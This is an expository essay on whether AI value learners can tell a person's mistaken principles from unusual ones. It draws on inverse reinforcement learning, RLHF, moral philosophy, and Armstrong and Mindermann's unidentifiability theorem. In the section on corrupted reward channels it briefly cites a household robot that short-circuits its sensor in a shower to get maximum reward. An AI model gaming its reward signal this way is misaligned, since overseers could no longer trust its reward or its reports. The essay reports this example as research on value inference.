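# Can a value learner tell a mistaken principle from an unusual one?

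## What a value learner sees and what it must infer

A value learner is a system that infers what a person cares about from what the person does, chooses or says, in order to act on it. Examples include a map service that works out which roads drivers like and a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers. The inference is difficult for all such systems because people do not always act on what they care about, and some of the principles they do act on are errors. A principle is a general value or rule that guides many of a person's choices. A mistaken principle fails by some stated standard; for example, it may rest on a false belief or be one the person would give up on reflection. An unusual principle is one that is rare, and in a record of choices it can look exactly like a mistaken one.

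Several explanations could fit a saver who refuses interest every time a bank offers it. The saver may have ticked the wrong box once, and the bank copied the answer to every later account, making one mistake look like a habit. The saver may think interest is a charge that banks levy on deposits. The saver may have a religious principle against interest. Or the saver may have a real principle against profiting from other people's debts, but refuse interest only because they wrongly believe the bank deducts whatever savers turn down from what its borrowers owe.

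Some savers avoid interest because sharia bans it, and Islamic banks invest their deposits instead, as The Economist's *Why non-Muslims are converting to sharia finance* explains. The same article shows that choosing such a bank reveals little about a saver's reasons. Al Rayan Bank, Britain's biggest sharia-compliant retail bank by assets, estimated that about one in three of its customers were not Muslim, and competitive savings rates were attracting them.

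An assistant that manages savings has to treat these people differently. It should explain interest to the confused saver and offer to move the money. It should find the religious saver an account that respects the ban, and then stop raising the subject. For the saver who worries about borrowers, it should correct the factual mistake and leave the scruple alone. If it confuses these cases, one saver may keep losing money every year to a misunderstanding, and another may find their savings in something they consider sinful. The assistant also can't just copy what a saver has done before, because new options keep turning up. In a forum thread titled *I don't want Interest on my bank account*, one commenter guesses that the saver is Muslim. Another suggests an account that pays a "reward", then wonders whether a reward counts as interest, which depends on why the saver refuses interest.

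### Policy, reward function and planner

Three terms keep the visible and the hidden parts of this problem apart. A policy is the full rule that says what a person does in every situation. A reward function is a numerical stand-in for the person's values, and scores each action in each situation. Between them stands the planner, which is whatever turns values into behaviour, with all its rationality and bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as

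p(R) = π

where the planner p takes the reward function R and returns the policy π. False beliefs belong to the planner. The religious saver has a reward function that scores taking interest very low, and a sound planner. The confused saver has an ordinary reward function, on which more money is better, and a planner that mistakes interest for a fee. Both pairs return the same π, and π is all that a learner can observe. Armstrong and Mindermann prove something much more general, that a suitable planner will reconcile any reward function with any policy.

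### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations, which are records of someone acting, and searches for a reward function that would explain them. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and noted that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, works out how a roughly rational person with those values would act, compares that with the record, and adjusts the reward function until the two agree. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a large-scale application in which a model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million Google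 Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

After a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers train it further using human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. In the usual reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes, the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is 1/(1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it.

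These look like separate techniques, and mostly separate communities use them, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that they share a template. A comparison is a choice between two options on display. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done instead, even though nobody wrote the list down. In both cases the learner needs some assumption about how choices relate to values, and the usual one is noisy rationality:

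P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

People mostly choose what they value more, and go wrong more often when the options are close in value. The Boltzmann model describes this with a number, β, that sets how reliably they choose the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to choosing the best option every time. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and traces it to the choice theory that Luce published in 1959.

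### The saver in numbers

Suppose the bank offers two accounts that are identical except that one pays interest. In the learner's model, a saver is either an ordinary saver, who values the interest account 2 points above the plain one, or an objector, who values it 2 points below. With β set to 1, a saver refuses interest with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the value of the interest account minus the value of the plain one. This probability is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 12 per cent, for the ordinary saver and 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88 per cent, for the objector.

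Suppose 5 per cent of savers are objectors. Each refusal multiplies the odds that this saver is one of them by exp(4)/exp(2), or about 7.4. The probability is 28 per cent after one refusal, 74 per cent after two, and 99.9 per cent after five.

As a way of handling slips this is quite sensible. One refusal could be a wrong click, so the estimate stays well short of certainty, whereas an ordinary saver would click wrongly five times running only about once in 40,000 cases. (The saver whose bank copied the ticked box defeats even this. The record shows five refusals, the saver made one choice, and the calculation counts it five times.)

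The list of candidates can also include a confused saver, who has ordinary values but a mistaken belief that makes the interest account look 2 points worse. This saver refuses the account with probability 88 per cent, the same as a saver who objects on principle, so refusals cannot distinguish the two. If 3 per cent of savers object on principle and 2 per cent have misunderstood, the odds between those explanations remain 3 to 2 even after a thousand refusals. A learner that assumes only noisy rationality does worse. Its list has no confused saver, so it attributes the misunderstanding to values with 99.9 per cent confidence.

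The cases differ in whether the error repeats. A systematic error recurs in the same form across choices, so more data do not average it out. Noisy rationality does not account for such errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who fitted the formula perfectly would have to know the value of every action perfectly. The confused saver plainly does not know this.

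Preference training has the same gap. Developers usually fix the rationality parameter β at a single constant, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that this treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise. But people tend to make the same errors. In a problem from Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judge it more likely that Linda is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Training a reward model on another thousand people's answers would only reinforce the error.

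The formula has two further ambiguities. First, halving β and doubling every value changes no probability, so choice data fix only the product of the two, as Pitis notes. An observer therefore cannot distinguish a saver who mildly dislikes interest and chooses carefully from one who loathes it and chooses carelessly. Second, the noise has two possible interpretations. Economists arrived at the same formula separately, and Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version the person always picks what is best and only looks random because an observer cannot see everything that matters to them. In an early Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, the randomness instead represented failures of optimisation. For a single choice between two accounts, both interpretations give identical probabilities, so those probabilities cannot show whether an out-of-character refusal is a mistake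 or a preference whose reason nobody recorded.

### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a thought experiment, the "easy goal inference problem", to test whether enough data would resolve these difficulties. The learner has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano judged the problem wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

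The saver's table would list what the saver does after reading a definition of interest, after talking with a cleric, and after finding that a hundred pounds of interest has arrived by accident. Suppose the saver would start taking interest after reading a certain leaflet. The table would then show a refusal before the leaflet and an acceptance after it, but nothing in it would mark either as the mistake. The leaflet may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or it may have been good salesmanship that wore down a sound principle. Most people would reasonably want to see what the leaflet said, but they would then be relying on a view about which influences improve a person's judgement, and that view does not come from the table. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as rational or valuable that observation alone cannot supply.

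Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person yields only perfect imitation. A system that imitated the confused saver would go on refusing interest on the saver's behalf forever. To do better than the person, a system has to discard part of the person's policy, and its model of human error determines which part. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," Christiano writes. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model in machine learning, can't show which saver is mistaken, because the confused saver's refusals are just as predictable as the religious saver's.

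Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, and the Google Maps result fits this. He doubts they are good enough for designing a city or running a company. Religion and ideas about justice affect even a seemingly narrow task like choosing a savings account, so the size of a decision is a poor guide to whether a simple error model is good enough. Christiano also suspects, without offering a proof, that describing how humans fall short of rationality would be no easier than describing human behaviour completely.

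### Five kinds of error

"Mistake" has so far covered several different things. They differ in how far data can reveal them.

A slip, or one-off failure to act on one's own principle, is the easy case. A value learner can detect it by comparing it with the rest of the person's behaviour, if the record contains enough separate choices.

A false belief can steer every choice a person makes in some area, so seeing the same choice repeated doesn't help a value learner tell a mistake from an unusual principle. Other evidence may help. The saver who mistakes interest for a charge will probably call it one if asked what interest is, and will probably behave differently after learning what it is. The saver with the wrong idea about borrowers is harder to spot, because they will give a principle if asked for their reason.

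Someone can also have sound values and true beliefs but reason badly from them. For example, a religious saver might conclude that a ban on interest forbids any gain on savings, and so turn down a share of profits that the same tradition permits. To an observer who sees only the refusal, this looks like a stricter principle. To find the mistake, the observer has to learn how the saver reached the conclusion, and then see whether the saver drops it when shown the faulty step.

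A record of choices can hide or misrepresent a conflict between principles. A saver may object to interest and also feel bound to save as much as possible for a child's education. If the saver always refuses interest, the record never shows the second principle. If the saver accepts interest one year and refuses it the next, a noisily rational model will infer a low β, as though the saver were careless rather than torn. Varying the stakes can show how much money it takes to change the saver's choice, but not whether the saver weighs the two principles correctly.

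The remaining kind of error is in a fundamental value, one that the person does not derive from anything else. A saver might know exactly what interest is and what it does to borrowers, reason carefully, feel no conflict, and still refuse interest because taking it seems wrong in itself. Questions would reveal no hidden belief, and there is no faulty step to correct. If this saver is mistaken, further choices would not expose the mistake, and no learner could look for it until someone had said what makes such a value an error.

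## What could make a value mistaken

The last of these savers understands interest, reasons carefully, and refuses it because taking it seems wrong in itself. Philosophers have disagreed about people like this for nearly three centuries. Some think they can't be making any kind of mistake. Others think they can, but that studying them would never reveal it. Anyone who wants a value learner to detect mistaken principles has to take a position on this, because the positions differ over where the error would be.

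### Faults in beliefs and faults in desires

The most restrictive standard comes from David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume argues that a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, cannot contradict the facts because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world. Being angry is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion can therefore be called unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief that something exists, or if the person picks means that won't achieve the end. Without one of these faults, Hume sees nothing contrary to reason in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or in choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight unease. Even when a passion rests on a false belief, he adds, the fault strictly lies in the belief and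 not in the passion.

By this standard, the saver who thinks interest is a charge has made a mistake, because the charge doesn't exist. So has the saver who refuses interest to spare borrowers, because refusing doesn't help them. Neither has a faulty value. The religious saver is harder to judge. If the refusal depends on a belief about what God commands, it is an error on Hume's test when that belief is false, so even the narrowest standard can require a value learner to assess theological claims.

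Hume also predicted that passions yield at once when people see that a supposition behind them is false. Someone who wants a fruit for its taste, for example, stops wanting it on learning that it tastes bad. If he was right, an observer could correct the belief and see whether the desire goes away. But Hume was probably too optimistic. A saver who has turned down interest for thirty years might feel uneasy about it long after learning what it is.

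Hume's account has the odd consequence that giving in to temptation need not be a mistake. He describes it as a violent passion defeating a calm one, whereas people tend to say that passion has defeated reason. He thinks they mistake calm desires for reason because those desires cause so little commotion. Suppose the religious saver takes a tempting interest rate one afternoon and regrets it by evening. By Hume's standard, the choice was not an error if the saver knew exactly what it involved. A value learner that disregards the choice and keeps the long-standing principle is making a sensible but normative assumption that calm desires represent the person's values.

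Bernard Williams developed Hume's position in *Internal and external reasons*. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he has. On this view, people's reasons come from what already motivates them, which includes loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as plain desires. A desire provides no reason for an action if it exists only because of a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the action would satisfy it. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he believes it is gin, and drinking it won't satisfy his desire for gin.

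Williams points out that if the man drinks, his desire and belief explain the act just as they would if the bottle held gin. As with the confused saver, predicting the act would not reveal the mistake.

Williams allows for more kinds of correction than Hume's two. By deliberating, people may find that they can satisfy two desires by taking them in turn, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. They may also imagine an outcome vividly and stop wanting it. On this view, a principle can be mistaken if its holder would drop it after deliberating soundly from existing motives, but not merely because other people's motives would lead elsewhere. In a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family of soldiers insists that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams accepts that people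 can sensibly call someone cruel, selfish or imprudent for lacking a motive, but he thinks it is "bluff" to add that the person is irrational.

Even this standard is hard to apply. Williams describes a person who needs medicine but persuasively denies any interest in staying healthy. He thinks observers will tend to suppose that the person must want to be well at some level, and will rarely believe they know that the person doesn't. An assistant could just as easily assume that every saver must really want more money.

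The standard is also vague. Williams accepts this, and sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". Suppose the religious saver spends a winter imagining being poor in old age, and the objection to interest fades. The saver may have deliberated or may have lost a faith. If there is no fact about which happened, there is also no fact about whether the old principle was mistaken, and more data about the saver won't help. Williams counts the vagueness as a merit in a theory of practical reasoning, but it may be a problem for an engineer who has to write the standard down as a rule.

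### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Other philosophers think that a desire can be irrational even if no false belief lies behind it. The best-known example is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares a great deal, and equally, about all his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit stipulates that the indifference is a bare fact, so the man has no theory about Tuesdays that someone could correct.

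Parfit objects that the man draws an arbitrary line. Parfit's Critical Present-aim Theory allows this objection. It holds that people who know the facts and think clearly have most reason to do whatever best fulfils those of their present desires that are not irrational. Hume would have left out the requirement that the desires not be irrational.

The restriction is mild. On this theory, it need not be irrational for people to care more about a cause, or about those they love, than about their own interests. It may not even be irrational for them to care more about what is happening to them now than about what will happen to them later. The restriction does not rule out a principle merely because it costs a saver money every year.

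It is much less clear how anyone would show that a line is arbitrary. People who refuse to work on the Sabbath also treat one day of the week differently, and they can explain why. The religious saver rejects interest but accepts a share of profits, which may look arbitrary to someone who sees only two payments of the same size. Parfit's example is convincing because he tells us there is no explanation. If a real patient had a run of painful Tuesday appointments, anyone would first suspect a practical reason, such as the clinic's opening hours, rather than indifference to pain on Tuesdays.

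Parfit later used the same thought against subjectivism, the family of views on which all our reasons come from our own desires or similar attitudes. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel sets out what he takes to be Parfit's favourite argument, which is that we have reasons now to avoid future agony, subjective accounts cannot vindicate this, and so we must reject them. Sobel accepts that we have such reasons. A subjectivist who agrees could say that the desires a person will have on Tuesday already provide reasons on Monday. The man will want very badly to be out of agony when it comes, so on this view his planning would be a mistake by a standard drawn entirely from his own desires. A value learner with enough data about his Tuesdays could apply that standard.

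Sharon Street gave a more radical reply in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. An "ideally coherent eccentric", who has a bizarre value but knows all the facts and is fully consistent, therefore makes no mistake. She thinks this seems implausible only because philosophers describe such people in a sentence or two, so she describes them in more detail.

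The philosopher Richard Chappell summarises Street's treatment of the Tuesday case in a critical blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). If the man's preferences flip at midnight, as Parfit's description implies, then on other days he plots to make any agony fall on a Tuesday, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. Street can agree that something has gone wrong with him, because his own aims defeat one another. If the indifference instead lasts through Tuesday, he lies on the operating table and does not mind, so his aims no longer conflict. He is extremely strange, but it is hard to name anything he has got wrong.

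Chappell thinks these two readings leave out a third. A man could suffer on Tuesday as horribly as anyone would and still say, while it is happening, that he would book the same operation again because it is only Tuesday. His agony is real, but his preferences never change, so his selves do not conflict. Street would have to call him strange but not mistaken. Many people will find that harder to accept than her verdict on the man who feels no distress.

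Street's standard also needs a theory of coherence, and such theories are contested. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, discusses a puzzle by Richard Zeckhauser. Suppose you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, and you can pay to remove one bullet first. Most people say they would pay less if the revolver held four bullets than if it held only one, but orthodox decision theory implies that they should pay more.

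The argument replaces the four-bullet game with a two-round game. The first round has three bullets, and you cannot pay. If you survive, the second round has two bullets, and you can pay to remove both. If you don't pay, your chance of surviving both rounds is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, the same as with four bullets. If you pay, it is 1/2 × 1, or 1/2, the same as with three. So the two games offer the same choice, and surely you would pay more to remove both bullets from a gun that holds two than to remove the only bullet from a gun that holds one.

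Gibbard finds this convincing but notes that experts still dispute the principles behind it. If he is right, most people are incoherent about a simple choice between money and survival, but if he is wrong, a value learner that enforced the orthodox theory would correct people who had made no error.

### The coherent Caligula

The ideally coherent Caligula is a harder case for Street than the man who is careless about his own Tuesdays, because that man harms only himself. Street takes the example from *Morality as consistency in living* (Gibbard 1999), an essay on the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. This version of the notoriously cruel Roman emperor knows all the facts and reasons without error. His aims fit together perfectly, and above all he wants to make other people suffer. If mistakes are always failures by a person's own standards, he isn't making one.

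Street accepts this. She concedes less than one might expect, because Caligula's victims keep every reason they had to stop him, and so does everyone else. They can also call him cruel, which is true and which Williams would allow. But Street gives up the claim that Caligula has overlooked or miscalculated something.

Street's critics can also object that her grounds for calling a tyrant mistaken weaken as his cruelty becomes purer. Real tyrants are seldom coherent. They believe false things about their victims and often want loyalty or affection that their cruelty drives away, so Street can find plenty of errors in them. But on her view, a tyrant who wants nothing except suffering is making no mistake. Many people think this gets things backwards. Her defenders can answer that the purer tyrant is worse and more dangerous, but that "mistaken" is the wrong word for what is wrong with him.

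By Street's standard, Caligula's principle is unusual but not mistaken, so calling a principle unusual does not imply that it is harmless or that a machine ought to serve it. A value learner that finds no error in what someone wants still has to consider how fulfilling that want would affect other people.

### Wrong with all the facts in hand

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. For them, the coherent Caligula can be wrong, and so could the Tuesday man or the saver. Gibbard, who is not a realist of this kind, explains an argument by G. E. Moore often used to support the view. On this argument, two people could agree about everything in empirical science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not have missed any natural fact, confused any concept or reasoned badly.

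So even a complete description of the saver, including every belief, choice and neuron, would leave open whether interest is wrong. To find out, the realist has to investigate interest itself. Some realists think that moral facts are natural facts, and for them a study of how lending affects borrowers, rather than a study of the saver, might settle the question.

It is hard to say how anyone acquires the kind of moral knowledge Moore had in mind. Gibbard describes humans as evolved animals and finds nothing in that description that would let them detect non-natural moral facts. He dismisses the idea of an inner eye that inspects such facts. People also rely on intuition in mathematics, but our ability to get arithmetic right is tied to practical abilities such as counting the pebbles in a basket, and he sees no similar tie for non-natural moral facts. Realism therefore allows that a person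 might be making a deep mistake, but it doesn't give an observer a way to find it.

Perhaps greater intelligence would correct mistaken values. A forum essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, questions the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It argues that Parfit's man would start caring about all days equally if he were fully rational, because he would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. It applies the same reasoning to a being millions of times cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann. Street would reject the claim about the man. Even a realist needs the further premise that skill at prediction and planning brings insight into what is worth wanting, because we can imagine the coherent Caligula with any amount of that skill.

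Philosophers still disagree about realism. In a 2006 paper, Street imagined communities that use the word "good" for different properties, and argued that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose use is better. Timothy Williamson replies in *Good as Usual* (2025) that both communities could still be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees with him, arguing that all that depends on us is which property our word refers to. That seems a fair defence of realism, but it would be of little help to a machine's designers. If a banker and an objector mean different things by "wrong", both may be speaking the truth about interest, but the machine still has to decide what to do with the money.

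### Whether a person can doubt their own deepest values

Expressivists think moral judgements express attitudes or plans rather than describe a special kind of fact. In Gibbard's version, thinking you ought to do something is much like planning to do it. Thinking an act wrong is, roughly, thinking that it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it. A complete biological account of a saver would include these thoughts and their effects, but no fact about whether the saver had reached the right conclusion. Someone who calls the saver's principle mistaken is rejecting it as a way to live.

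This holds even for theories based on what a person would want after ideal reflection. Gibbard imagines a father on a riverbank who can save either his own daughter or two children of strangers. Suppose psychologists could show that you would judge that he ought to save his daughter if you were fully informed, alert and calm. You could then conclude that he ought to, but only because you had already decided to trust judgements made in those conditions, which is not a finding of psychology. Gibbard says that if everyone agreed on the conditions, the hard parts of ethics would in practice become questions of psychology, but he thinks we have not reached that agreement.

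An expressivist also has to explain what people mean when they admit that they might be wrong. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to make sense of such realist-sounding remarks without realism. As Ridge describes Blackburn's account in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, people who say this are worrying that some change for the better, perhaps learning more or thinking more clearly, would lead them to abandon the belief.

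Andy Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that Blackburn's account of moral error works for ordinary mistakes but fails for fundamental ones. Suppose that Anna believes cruelty is wrong, and that no change she would count as an improvement would lead her to give up the belief. On Blackburn's account, she can then conclude that she is not mistaken. The coherent Caligula's approval of cruelty is just as stable by his own standards, but Anna can still call him mistaken because she judges him by her own standards of improvement, and he falls far short of them. She therefore has to think that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that she can't, and Caligula could make the same argument about her.

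Ridge replies that Egan treats Blackburn's account as the only one open to a quasi-realist. *I Might be Fundamentally Mistaken* argues that the debate has not yet reached the central issue and still needs something more general. James Lenman, in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), reads the charge as one of smugness and tries to answer it by examining the vice of smugness and the virtue that opposes it. That may well make Anna less smug, but it is less clear that it gives her a way to think that her most stable belief is false, which is what Egan said was missing. An expressivist could also concede that nobody can coherently think this about themselves, and stop trying to preserve everything that realists say.

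The asymmetry could have practical effects. If designers measured improvement by their own most settled principles, the system would treat a user's equally settled principle as mistaken whenever it conflicted with theirs.

### Standards of error compared

| Position | What makes a principle mistaken | Could facts about the person's psychology or behaviour show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's view of the passions | It rests on a false belief, or the person has chosen means that will not achieve the end. Strictly, the belief is at fault. | Partly. They can show which belief supports the principle. Whether the belief is false usually depends on the rest of the world. |
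| Williams's internal reasons | The person would drop it after deliberating soundly, with true beliefs, from existing motives. | Largely, together with facts about the world. Some borderline cases may have no answer. |
| Parfit's irrational desires | It draws an arbitrary distinction, even if every belief behind it is true. | Partly. They can show that the person has no further reason for the distinction. Calling it arbitrary takes a normative judgement. |
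| Street's coherence standard | It conflicts with what follows from the person's own values and the facts. | Yes, in principle, once someone has supplied the relevant facts and a theory of coherence. |
| Moral realism | It conflicts with a moral truth that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. | No. Even complete knowledge of the person does not settle the matter. |
| Expressivism | No further fact makes it mistaken. To call it mistaken is to reject it by one's own standards. | No. Such facts can inform the verdict, but the verdict also depends on the standards of whoever gives it. |

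## Why the same behaviour fits any set of values

Williams and Street both judge a principle by what its holder already cares about. To apply either standard, a value learner would first have to find out what the saver cares about, and the obvious evidence is the saver's behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved, in a 2018 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone cares about.

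### The theorem and its proof

The learner in the proof has an accurate model of the world and, as in Christiano's thought experiment, the saver's complete policy, so watching the saver for longer would add no information. It only has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, and the learner must find the compatible pair that describes the saver correctly.

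Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Then p(R) = π.

Conversely, any planner that can produce π at all will produce it for some reward function, which is true by definition.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. People do act against their values, and a learner that doesn't know how far this goes can't use their behaviour to rule out a planner that ignores their values entirely, even though such a planner hardly plans and may look like a trick. Milder planners cause the same problem. If the learner guesses that a saver who refuses interest actually wants it, the refusals fit both a planner that mistakes interest for a charge and one that panics at bank forms.

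Reasoning with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. A thousand refusals left the earlier odds between principle and misunderstanding exactly where they started, and the general formula shows why:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The learner works out how likely a policy is for someone with given values by summing over all planners, each weighted by P(p), its probability before any observation. Without those weights, this likelihood is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, which is that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without an extra assumption.

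### Watching the saver in more situations

Researchers already knew that the same behaviour can fit more than one set of values, and they had remedies for the known ambiguities. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divided these ambiguities into two classes.

The class called representational is mostly harmless. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as counting in dollars or cents makes no difference. This class also includes a person who values all outcomes equally, because any behaviour is optimal for them.

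Experimental unidentifiability arises when the person has never faced a choice that would separate two reward functions. A saver who turns down an interest account may dislike interest or the app that comes with the account. Offering the account without the app would help show which. Amin and Singh proved that a learner free to design any environment can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, using only a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

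A learner confined to one environment does less well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the current version of this result, which is that even if the person acts optimally apart from noise of a known kind, their behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential. A potential assigns a number to each situation. The person in effect gains that number on arriving and loses it on leaving, so it doesn't change any decision.

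All of these results assume that the person chooses well, or badly in a way the learner already understands, so each new environment yields reliable evidence about values. But the confused saver would mislead the learner in every environment, with or without the app, at 2 per cent interest or at 10. The policy in Theorem 1 already covers every experiment Amin and Singh could design, so the learner has no further situations to try. Explaining interest to the saver may change their behaviour, but as with Christiano's lookup table, the policy doesn't show that the change is a correction. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add irrationality as a third source of ambiguity and consider it worse than the other two.

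### How much a wrong guess can cost

This ambiguity matters because compatible reward functions can recommend substantially different actions, as a bound on the possible losses shows.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper measures failure by regret, the gap between the true reward an agent collects and the most it could have collected. If the signal could be wrong in any way at all, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

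The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1. In the mirror world, a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the sensor's fault differs so that every reading stays the same. The robot can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both. Suppose that over t steps the best possible total reward is M, the worst is m, and the robot collects G.

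- In the original world its regret is M − G.
- In the mirror world it collects t − G and could have collected t − m, so its regret is G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible in that world, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the world where M − m is greatest gives the bound.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result by treating behaviour as the faulty signal. A saver's policy may be a distorted signal of their values, and a learner that knows nothing about the distortion is in the robot's position. Suppose an assistant chooses an account each year for ten years. On one compatible reward function, a year with interest scores 1 and a year without scores 0, and on another the scores are reversed. An assistant that takes interest in k of the years has a regret of 10 − k on the first and k on the second. It minimises its worst-case regret by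 taking interest in five years and refusing it in the other five. This loses half the attainable value whichever reward function is right, so it serves the confused saver and the religious saver equally badly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches the same answer for a two-state world, where no policy beats alternating between the states.

The bound describes a worst case. A learner with sensible prior beliefs would expect to do much better, but the theorem assumes that the learner has none. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the readings and the truth. Their positive results all limit where faults can occur, for instance by reserving a set of situations that the designers have checked. The equivalent for savers would be a set of choices that someone has vouched for. A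 reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft thought that transferring the bound had taken little work, and advised them to emphasise their findings on simplicity instead.

### Five accounts of one saver

Theorem 1 permits endless compatible pairs, and the table shows a few of them for the saver who thinks interest is a charge. The first three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which reproduce the policy without explaining it. The fourth is the intended pair, the one a reasonable observer would want the learner to find. The fifth negates both the planner and the values of the fourth. Negating a planner means giving it the opposite values, so −p(R) = p(−R), and the two negations cancel to give the same policy as the fourth pair.

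| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant maximising this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the saver's policy whatever the values | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for doing exactly what the saver does, 0 for anything else | Refuse interest for ever |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for doing exactly what the saver does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the saver does |
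| Intended: pursues its values, but takes interest for a charge | More money is better | Explain interest and offer to move the money |
| Negated: works against its values, and takes interest for a charge | Less money is better | Get rid of the saver's money |

The rows differ on whether the saver has made a mistake. On the indifferent and greedy accounts, the saver never makes one, while on the anti-greedy account, everything the saver does is a mistake. On the intended account, the saver handles money sensibly except for the mistake of refusing interest. On the negated account, the saver wants to be poor but usually fails, and refusing interest is one of the few choices that happen to serve that goal.

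The greedy account is quite close to the truth for some people, such as a saver who refuses interest because taking it seems wrong in itself. But applied to a whole life, it treats every slip and forgotten password as something the person values. A learner that adopted it would interpret every mistaken principle as an unusual one.

### Whether simplicity picks out the right account

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they choose among them partly by preferring simple ones. Results like Theorem 1 usually stop being a practical worry once a learner also prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that this preference doesn't help a learner infer values from behaviour.

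Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a string of a million random digits has high complexity because the program has to contain more or less the whole string. A learner with a simplicity prior gives more initial weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. In the standard version, each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

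The measure depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes pages to write. For any two languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, the length of a translation program, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which a few elementary operations, such as running a planner on a reward function or negating both, take little code. A language is c-reasonable if each conversion between pairs used in the proofs adds at most c to a pair's complexity.

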